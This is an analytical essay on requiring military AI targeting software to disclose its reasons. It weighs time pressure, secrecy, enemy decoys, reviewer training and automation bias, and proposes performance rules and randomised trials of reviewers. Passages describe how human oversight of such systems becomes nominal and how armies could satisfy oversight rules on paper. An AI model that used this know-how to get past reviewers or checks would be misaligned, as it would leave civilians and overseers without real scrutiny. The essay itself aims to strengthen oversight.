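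If the launchers stay in place for only 20 minutes, explaining every label makes the army miss a large share of its chances to hit them. Showing a warning only when a source contradicts the label makes it miss very few. Lack of time is therefore a strong argument against long explanations for every target, but not against short, rare warnings.

Time pressure also affects only some strikes. American doctrine distinguishes deliberate targeting, which staffs usually plan 24 to 96 hours ahead, from dynamic targeting of things that appear during an operation. Because a building doesn't move, planners have days to look for signs that it has become a school. Lowrance and colleagues point out that vehicles will often have moved since the plan was made, which will push more targets into the dynamic category. But analysts can examine the evidence that a man belongs to an armed group long before they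 know where he will be. By the officers' account, the 20 seconds spent on each Lavender name reflected the army's decision about how much labour to use at least as much as the speed of events.

Mysyshyn told the congressional commission that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, Military Times reported. An army could use part of the saved time for checking, but that decision is up to its commanders, who usually adopt such software to strike faster.

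Lowrance and colleagues propose a control program that would combine the AI's confidence with the commander's tolerance for risk, let high-confidence detections skip the analysts' queue, and send the rest for inspection. An officer would still have to approve every strike. This would save time, but it relies heavily on the confidence score, which the paper treats as a probability. Like any rule that reserves human review for uncertain cases, it would let high-confidence mistakes skip the queue. The approving officer would then be the first person to look at them, and might reasonably assume that an analyst had already checked them.

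### Secrecy

*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, would give every recommendation a justification that can be traced to the data sources the software consulted, so that a person could use their own judgement to accept or reject it. But the reviewer may not be allowed to see those sources. If the software flags a target based on information from an informant inside an armed group, a detailed justification could identify him to anyone who reads the screen. Officers from allied countries may be working in the same headquarters, and they often have access to less intelligence.

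Secrecy is the biggest problem where reviewers most need the evidence. Anyone in the room can usually look at a drone picture of a van, but the case against a man may consist entirely of intercepted calls that some reviewers may not be cleared to hear. Contrary evidence can be secret too. For example, the man may be working for the attacker's own intelligence service, and the software can't show the reviewer that.

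Intelligence agencies already protect their sources by writing two versions of a report, one of which leaves out how they got the information. Targeting software could do something similar. The reviewer might read "one intercepted call, 11 days old, speaker not identified", which would give her good grounds for doubt without revealing whose phone it was. The software could also give each source a code number, so that she could tell when two reports relied on the same call. If the target were secretly working for her own side, an instruction to contact another office before striking would be enough.

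With these substitutes, someone else decides what goes into the summary, and a reviewer who reads "reliable source reports weapons in the house" can't ask how the source knows. When the details matter, someone with the necessary clearance has to examine the evidence and have the power to stop the strike. Gillibrand's bill permits this because it allows a chain of accountable decision-makers instead of one. A rule that gave reasons only to people with clearance, and none to the officer who approved the strike, would not provide adequate verification. Secrecy is a good reason to change what each person sees, but not to show everyone only a label.

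### Deception

*Prediction and Judgment*, an article in *International Security*, argues that AI makes good data and clear human judgement more valuable in war. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Artificial Intelligence Increases the Importance of Humans in War* (2022), predicts that both will become attractive targets for an opponent. Displaying a system's reasons could make such attacks easier, because screens get photographed, laptops get captured, and users talk about the system. An enemy who learned which features count most could avoid them or make something harmless display them.

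Planted contrary evidence would be especially dangerous for civilians if commanders responded by ignoring such evidence altogether.

An enemy can learn a good deal about how the software picks targets without seeing the screen, by noticing which of its own vehicles and people are attacked. Hiding the software's reasons from the attacker's staff does not prevent this and makes it harder for them to notice when the enemy is deceiving the software. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such software may perform poorly against irregular tactics that its training data does not cover. Seeing that the label "missile carrier" depends on one easily faked feature gives an analyst a reason to look for other evidence, which the label alone does not.

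The software's reasons are also useful when examined across many targets. If the share of flags that rest mainly on one feature doubles in a week, the enemy may be planting decoys, or civilians may have changed their habits because of the fighting. Engineers could spot the change from stored records without adding anything to the reviewer's screen. Keeping the general rules and cutoffs secret while disclosing the evidence about each target would give the enemy less to exploit than publishing the whole scoring system, but it would not remove the risk.

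### Training

Officers know more about weapons than online workers do, and armies can train them to use a particular system. The cadets' results are encouraging on this point, but Kahn and colleagues did not test whether training caused them. The cadets had also chosen a military career, passed a selection process and started out better at the task, which could also explain the results.

The results from nine countries suggest that a little training could make things worse, since people with a moderate background in AI deferred to it most. An afternoon's introduction might give a sceptical analyst enough confidence to trust the software but too little knowledge to recognise its faults. This is a guess, because the survey compared different people and did not train any of them.

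Experience with an AI system can also teach people its errors. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its kind of error after the researchers took it away. An analyst who spends two years confirming a detector's labels may come to see vehicles as the detector does, which would make her expertise a poor check on it. Horowitz and Kahn point to habit as a factor in two accidents in 2003 that involved Patriot missile batteries and killed three people. The batteries' automated tracking and identification systems had failed, and established practice had favoured the automatic settings.

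People don't necessarily become more independent of an adviser after working with it for a long time. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then considered how many soldiers' lives to trade for civilians' lives in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the choice with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 cadets changed their answer, in almost equal proportions for robot and human advisers. After the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no comparison group of newcomers, and the question had no correct answer. But the result matters for judgements about acceptable civilian harm, because software that presents only one consideration may change the decision. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing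 values at the same time.

Armies can guard against bad habits by choosing what reviewers practise. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Reviewers who rarely meet mistakes in training are likely to stop looking for them. Trainers can include wrong recommendations in exercises and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

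CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends using such tools in command centres during real operations to build a community of experienced users. This would give people practice under real pressure, but if they never find out which targets were wrong, they will mostly learn to agree with the software. The Army War College's *Fighting with Data* (2026) argues that past performance and transparency are not enough to judge opaque systems, and that staff should ask whether a system suits their situation. An analyst can learn to judge this, but only if the software shows her enough about the current target.

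### Delay and military advantage

Arguments about disclosure often assume that protecting civilians slows an army down and that the delay gets its soldiers killed. A rough calculation shows when the delay from an extra check would do more harm than the check prevents. Suppose 10 percent of recommendations are wrong, the check would catch 60 percent of those, and a wrong strike is four times as bad as missing a real target. If missing a real target counts as one unit of harm, the check prevents 0.1 × 0.6 × 4 = 0.24 units per recommendation. The delay causes 0.9 × *e* units, where *e* is the chance that a real target escapes during the check. The check is worth making unless *e* is above about 27 percent.

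For a building, the chance of escape is close to zero, so almost any useful check is justified. For a truck on a road, it may be high. If missing a particular launcher would be as bad as a wrong strike, because it is about to fire at a city, the limit falls from 27 percent to about 7 percent. Commanders then have a good case for objecting to delay, but that case does not justify skipping checks on buildings.

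The opposing view is that careful review makes an army more effective. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that Western governments should treat good oversight as a strategic advantage, because a lawful strike can still split a coalition, end secret peace talks or turn local people against the attacker. In its example, software may correctly identify an enemy commander and estimate few civilian deaths, but killing him could prolong the war because he is exploring a ceasefire. The commentary proposes using AI as a permanent red team that tests recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria, and says this could improve oversight without slowing operations. It concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves, and it reports no test of the red team.

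Information that exposes a targeting mistake before a strike helps the army as well as the civilians at risk. If an army mistakes a plumber's van for a missile launcher and fires at it, it wastes a missile and leaves the real launcher intact.

Military effectiveness and civilian protection can diverge when a disclosure persuades reviewers to accept more of the software's recommendations but doesn't help them catch a larger share of its errors, as seems to have happened with the dashboard in the drone-network experiment. A commander could welcome that result because his staff would hit more real targets with the same software. Military enthusiasm for explanation panels may therefore be well founded, but it isn't evidence that the panels protect civilians.

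## How a disclosure requirement could be written and tested

A legislature that wants explanation panels to protect civilians, and not only to speed up approvals, can write a display rule, which specifies what the screen must show, or a performance rule, which specifies how many wrong recommendations reviewers must catch when using the system. A performance rule leaves the design of the screen to the army and its contractors. The Senate bills contain several display rules, most of them vague, but set no minimum catch rate.

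### Display rules and performance rules

A good display rule would be short and specific. It might say that nobody can accept a recommendation until the screen has shown the date of the latest observation, the sources the system used, any record it found that contradicts the label, and the databases it did not search. An inspector could check this in an afternoon by opening 50 recommendations. The rule would work from the first day, before anyone knew how often the system was wrong, and it would work for recommendations about people, where the army may never learn whether the label was right. After a strike, investigators would know what the screen had shown the officer.

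But a display rule can make reviewers perform worse. A law requiring every system to list the features that most influenced its output would mandate the kind of panel that led people to accept more advice without catching more errors.

A performance rule avoids this because it rewards only results. Airports already work under one. In threat image projection, software adds stored X-ray images of guns and bombs to pictures of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. At the airport in the study, screeners caught 88 percent of the inserted threats on average.

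The airport rule applies to the individual screener. A performance rule for targeting should cover the whole process, including the software, the staffing and the time allowed for each target. Otherwise a commander could give analysts 20 seconds per name and blame them for the errors they missed.

The rule also needs a limit on false rejections, since a reviewer who rejects every recommendation catches every wrong one. And it needs a limit on the software's error rate, because reviewers who catch the same share of errors approve more wrong targets when the software makes more errors. Suppose reviewers catch 75 percent of wrong recommendations and reject 10 percent of right ones. If 2 percent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, they approve 5 wrong targets. If 20 percent are wrong, they approve 50.

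### Complying on paper

An army could satisfy a display rule by putting the contrary evidence on a second tab that nobody opens, or by attaching the same caveat to every target. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss a similar problem with the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk civilian systems. They warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass. An auditor's checklist might ask whether the overseer knows that people tend to overtrust AI, but the overseer can know that and still overtrust it.

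*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight", and they may be worse than having no rule. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that most research finds people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable. His evidence comes from government and other civilian settings, but a defence ministry that has bought a faulty system has the same incentive to avoid accountability.

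Armies could cheat on a performance rule too. They could plant easy errors, send their best analysts, give them unlimited time, or test one version of the software and use another. They could also repeat the test until they passed. Reviewers who catch 70 percent of wrong recommendations on average would still meet a 75 percent standard about one time in ten on a test with 152 independent cases. With three attempts, their chance of passing at least once would be more than one in four. An outside body would therefore have to choose the cases and keep a record of every attempt.

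A harder problem is knowing which recommendations are wrong. Testers can establish that a van carried pipes, but when the software flags a man from his phone records, they may have only another agency's opinion to check against.

### Combining the two

Langer and colleagues suggest adding an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear answer. That seems too lenient for targeting, because a panel can clearly pass the checklist and still lower the catch rate. A stricter rule would require every screen to show a few simple facts (dates, sources, contradictions and missing checks). It would allow heat maps, written reasons and confidence scores only after a trial showed that they help. The army would repeat the trial after any substantial change to the model, and would have to change the arrangement or stop using it if reviewers fell below the minimum.

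Some monitoring is possible without knowing the truth about each target. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, proposes comparing how often an operator overrides the machine with the machine's measured error rate. Suppose 10 percent of recommendations are wrong and an operator catches 60 percent of those. She should reject at least 6 in 100 on average, and the chance that she would accept 50 in a row is under 5 percent. If only 1 percent are wrong, a run of 50 acceptances is quite likely and is little evidence of poor review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases where the operator agreed with the system, and asking for a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Requiring a reason only for rejecting a target encourages operators to accept, because accepting takes less work.

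Much of this could fit into existing proposals. The HALO Act in the U.S. Senate would have the Pentagon develop benchmarks for "human-machine team performance", but it sets no minimum and makes it optional to test reviewers' responses.

### A trial of a disclosure

The trial itself resembles a drug trial, with reviewers in place of patients.

1. Testers collect wrong recommendations that the software really made, in exercises or past operations, and a separate team establishes what each target was. The set should include misread images, old files and mistaken identities.
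2. They mix these into a queue of recommendations known to be right, in about the proportion that reviewers will meet in service. Each item keeps the score and explanation that the software produced for it.
3. They assign reviewers at random to the ordinary screen or to the same screen with the disclosure added. Both groups get equal training, the same deadlines and the same pressure to produce targets.
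4. The software records each decision, how long it took and whether the reviewer opened a source.
5. Testers compare catch rates, false rejection rates and time, following a plan they published before the trial.

They need all three measures because a higher catch rate may only mean that reviewers have become stricter. Suppose the disclosure raises the catch rate from 60 to 75 percent. If the false rejection rate stays at 10 percent, reviewers have become better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, and d′ rises from 1.53 to 1.96. If the false rejection rate doubles to 20 percent, d′ is 1.52, almost unchanged.

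### How many wrong recommendations the trial needs

A trial that is too small can miss a real improvement. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a standard formula for comparing two proportions. For two groups of equal size it reduces to:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of wrong recommendations each group must judge, p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, and p̄ is their average. The figure 1.96 accepts a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The figure 0.84 gives 80 percent power, meaning that the trial would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 60 to 75 percent, the sum is:

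n = [1.96 × 0.662 + 0.84 × 0.654]² / 0.15² ≈ 152

The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, as if 152 people each judged one wrong recommendation. But a careful reviewer will catch most of the errors she sees and a careless one will miss most of his, so 20 judgements by one person are worth less than one judgement from each of 20 people. To allow for this, statisticians multiply n by the design effect:

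D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In this formula, m is the number of wrong recommendations each reviewer judges, and ρ measures how much more alike one reviewer's results are than results from different reviewers. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* notes that most values of ρ fall between 0 and 0.20. The table uses 0.10.

| Wrong recommendations per reviewer | Design effect | Wrong recommendations judged per group | Reviewers per group |
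|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 152 | 152 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 213 | 43 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 441 | 23 |
| 40 | 4.9 | 745 | 19 |

Giving each reviewer more cases soon stops helping. At this value of ρ, the trial needs at least 16 reviewers per group, however many cases each one judges.

The trial is affordable. With 23 reviewers in each of the two groups and one wrong recommendation in ten, each reviewer would judge 200 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. At a minute each, this would take about 153 hours of staff time in total. Preparing the cases would probably cost more, because testers need a large pool of errors. If every reviewer saw the same 20 errors, the result might hold only for those 20.

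Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise in the catch rate from 60 to 65 percent, takes about 1,470 wrong recommendations per group, even before adjusting for the design effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends cutting the risk of a false finding from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises the figure of 152 to about 260. The drone-network experiment had about 19 people per group and six wrong verdicts each, or roughly 114 per group. The results gave no sign that explanations raised the catch rate, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate gain.

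### Planted errors and changing habits

Planting errors in a queue changes how people search it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes. Only one display in ten contained a T, and people tend to miss things that rarely appear. When the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a T, and told students the answer afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays and raised hardly any false alarms.

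A planted error could therefore be a safeguard as well as a test. But in a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the matching kind had been planted. Reviewers who practise on out-of-date files may get better at noticing old files but not drainpipes. The experiment also used letters on a plain background, which are much simpler to judge than a military target.

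Reviewers who expect planted errors may catch more errors than they would on an ordinary day. This makes a fixed minimum of 75 percent less reliable, but the comparison in a trial remains fairly sound because both groups see the same planted errors. Planted errors can also look fake. Screeners judged 34 percent of the airport images unrealistic in some way, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. An army that plants errors in live queues would also need a lock that makes it impossible to strike a planted target.

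Testers should assign the disclosure by reviewer rather than by recommendation, because a reviewer who sees it on half of her targets will carry the habits she forms there over to the rest. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that randomising single decisions gives biased results when people change with experience. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

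Their alternative design has some people use the tool throughout and some never. Others start using it partway through, and others lose it partway through. Applied to a disclosure panel, it would separate three things that a one-day trial mixes up or misses:

- the effect the first time a reviewer sees the panel
- the change after weeks of using it
- whether reviewers who lose the panel do worse than people who never had it

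A panel might help reviewers in the first week but go unnoticed by the sixth. The last comparison matters to an army whose networks may fail in battle. However, the design needs more reviewers and works only if the software stays the same throughout, which may be difficult to arrange during a war.

### Changes that may do more than an explanation

The same trial could test other changes to the reviewer's work. But finding out whether two changes reinforce each other takes about four times the sample, according to the guidelines on randomised trials, so an army might do better to test one complete package against its present screen.

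**The reviewer judges first.** In experiments, making people commit to an answer before they see advice has reduced overreliance on it. A rule based on this would require the software to hide its label until the reviewer had chosen one from a list that included "can't tell". The record would also show how often her first choice differed from the software's label and how often she then changed it to match. However, a vehicle's appearance in the queue is already a hint. Mixing in vehicles that the software did not flag would blur the hint, but reviewing them would take time.

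**The system withholds weak recommendations.** A cutoff removes low-scored recommendations before review, so it helps even if the reviewer is tired or hurried. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which 699 of the system's 1,000 recommendations were right, including 400 of the 500 with the highest scores. Reviewers are assumed to reject 60 percent of wrong recommendations and 20 percent of right ones, and a successful disclosure is assumed to raise the first figure to 75 percent.

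| Arrangement | Wrong targets approved | Right targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers see everything | 120 | 559 | 18% |
| Reviewers see everything, with a successful disclosure | 75 | 559 | 12% |
| System withholds all but the highest-scored 500 | 40 | 320 | 11% |
| Both | 25 | 320 | 7% |

Withholding prevents more wrong strikes than the successful disclosure, but it loses more than two-fifths of real targets. Its benefit is also somewhat overstated here, because people tend to be less vigilant when a system is confident. A rule would have to base the cutoff on the error rate measured in the area of use, and bar commanders from lowering it when they run short of targets. Staff could still use the withheld items to decide where to send a drone.

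A rule could require the software to let reviewers open each source in one step. This is the easiest change to make, and it follows from the finding that explanations help when they make checking easy. The link should open the relevant passage or picture, with its date, rather than a 40-page file. Testers can measure how often reviewers open the sources. If reviewers approve most targets without opening any, the link is doing little to help them check.

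If a second source were mandatory, the software would block approval until someone added evidence that the system had not used. The AI Act has a related rule for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. But the second person may rely on the same evidence as the first. If two reviewers each catch 60 percent of errors and judge independently, together they catch 84 percent. If each also rejects 20 percent of correct recommendations, together they reject 36 percent. If the second reviewer simply follows the first, the catch rate stays at 60 percent. Becker and colleagues report that studies of paired searchers disagree on whether the second person reduces missed targets.

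A second source is in principle the strongest of the four protections, because it can expose errors that no display of the first source would reveal. Requiring one also rules out the most targets, because some can't be confirmed in time. An emergency exception would be reasonable for a launcher about to fire, but if commanders could use it for buildings, they might override the rule as they reportedly overrode the alerts before the Minab strike.

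### Relying on tested accuracy

One alternative is to require no disclosure and spend the effort on testing the software. If a system is very accurate, a fallible reviewer can make the results worse. Suppose 5 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors and rejects 10 percent of right recommendations would stop 3 wrong strikes and block about 100 correct ones. Unless a wrong strike is more than 33 times as bad as a missed target, the review does more harm than good. The meta-analyses of people working with AI also suggest that human review can make an accurate system's results worse.

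This argument, like Wood's point about missiles that home in on radar, is much weaker when the target is a man in a city, because nobody can measure the 0.5 percent error rate it depends on. Testing the software alone would also miss faults that arise in use. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in business, proposes reporting the reliability, oversight burden and cost of a particular combination of people and AI instead of certifying the AI alone.

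Blind field tests would support letting the software approve targets without a reviewer if its error rate were low in each region and season, and if it approved fewer wrong targets alone than with a reviewer. The tests would need outside checks of what each target was. Even if the software passed, a commander would have to judge the expected harm to civilians.

### Leaving the design to commanders

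A statute requires the same screen in a dense city as on an open battlefield. Lowrance and colleagues make the best case for flexibility with their proposed control program. A commander would set the level of risk he accepted instead of the model's confidence threshold, because few commanders could say what a change in that threshold means in practice. For each target, the program would then require maximum, moderate or minimum human involvement. The commander might accept less risk near civilians and more when the enemy was about to overrun his troops. Analysts would also search some of the sensor data without prompts from the AI, to find what it had missed.

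A setting controlled by an officer would adapt faster than any law, and the officer knows the mission but also wants the targets. The officers who described Lavender and the officials who described Minab both reported that commanders relaxed a safeguard when they wanted to move faster. Lowrance and colleagues suggest experiments with their program but have not reported any.

Those experiments would support the proposal if reviewers caught enough errors at every setting and records from exercises showed commanders tightening the controls around civilians. A trial could also compare units that designed their own screens with units that used a prescribed one. Commanders could have much of this freedom under a performance rule, as long as no dial setting let the catch rate fall below the minimum.

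### Not using AI to recommend people

Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues against any reliance on AI to identify, select and engage targets. She is a lawyer who served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Her objections are strongest when the targets are people. A system that infers membership of an armed group from connections may flag a man because he and a fighter went to the same school or know someone in common. Operators under time pressure tend to favour action over inaction. Armies keep the details of their systems secret, so outsiders can't check the claimed error rates.

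Her strongest point is that even if an outsider confirmed a low margin of error, software that produces targets at an unprecedented rate would still put thousands of civilians at risk. At the figures claimed for Lavender, a 10 percent error rate on a list of 37,000 people would mean 3,700 errors. A better screen might reduce that number, but a slower method might never have produced a list that long.

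Some of her other arguments are weaker. She says that advertised success rates can mislead because some systems keep learning, so their error rates shift. That doesn't apply to a model that is no longer being trained, although its accuracy can still fall when conditions change. She also doesn't compare the software with human analysts, who might use the same phone records and make worse mistakes.

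Armies could also evade a ban by relabeling their software. The Israeli military already describes Lavender as a database, and a ban on "recommending" people might not cover a database that lets analysts sort the population by similarity to known militants. An effective ban would have to cover any software that scores or ranks people for attack, whatever its owners call it. It could still allow software to help find someone whom analysts had identified by other means.

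The case for a ban would be stronger if reviewers in a fair trial could not tell wrongly flagged people from rightly flagged ones, even with access to the records and plenty of time, or if armies could not establish the truth in enough cases to run the trial. It would be weaker if analysts using the software named fewer wrong people than analysts working without it, while finding the same number of real targets. That comparison should also count everyone each method listed, because a lower error rate can still lead to more civilian deaths if the list is much longer.
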